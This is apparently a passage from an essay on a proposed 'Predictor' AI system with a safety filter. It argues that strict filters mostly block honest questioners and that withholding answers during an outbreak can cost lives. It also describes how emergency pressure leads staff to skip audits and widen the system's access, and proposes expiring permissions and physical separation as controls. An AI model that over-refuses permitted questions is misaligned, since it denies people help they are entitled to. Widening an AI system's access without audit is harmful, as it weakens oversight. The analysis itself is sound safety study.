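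Stricter filters mostly block honest people, because honest people far outnumber malicious ones. Out of a million questions about a disease, perhaps 100 come from people who want to spread it. A filter that stops 99 per cent of those and mistakenly stops 1 per cent of the rest will block 99 malicious questions and 9,999 honest ones. Verified accounts for hospitals and laboratories would reduce mistakes, but would shut out an unknown researcher who notices something first.

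### What an emergency does to the safeguards

In an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, the Predictor would have little relevant data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causes that will operate in the future also operated in the past, which is reasonable for the laws of physics and chemistry. But the records may contain almost no information about how those causes combine in the new disease. An honest Predictor would report a lot of uncertainty, which would lead the filter to withhold more answers.

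The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is usually true, and says that situations in which silence is dangerous need a separate analysis. The filter can account for the lives an answer would save only if its designers have counted deaths from withheld answers as harm. If their definition covers only deliberate attacks, the filter won't count patients who die because doctors got no answer. Somebody would then have to rewrite the definition during the outbreak, with little time to test it.

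Officials would also press for the single best plan, and would probably define the goal broadly, as stopping the disease by any reasonable means. A list of ten modest plans would look like evasion. Millions of people would be following the published forecasts and changing their behaviour in ways the training data barely cover, so the answers to the hypothetical questions would be at their least reliable.

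Skipping a check can make sense to the person who skips it. Suppose an engineer writes a program overnight that lets the system order laboratory tests automatically, and auditing the program would take three days. If cases double every five days, they would grow by about half during the audit. Most people would switch the program on. If it worked well, the staff might then connect it to the drug ordering system. Epidemics tend to fade gradually, so there may be no obvious day to disconnect it.

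Agencies can do some of this work beforehand. They can write and audit emergency scaffolding, decide which hospitals get wider access, and make the extra permissions expire after 30 days unless a named official renews them. They can also practise with the system so that staff recognise its refusals. But a new kind of hazard will require questions and actions that nobody prepared, so people will have to write some of the code in a hurry.

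For that reason, it would be wise to keep the computer that runs the system physically separate from those that place orders and control equipment. A hastily written program could then do no worse than give bad advice. Someone would have to enter each order by hand, which would take a few minutes and give them a chance to notice if it made no sense.
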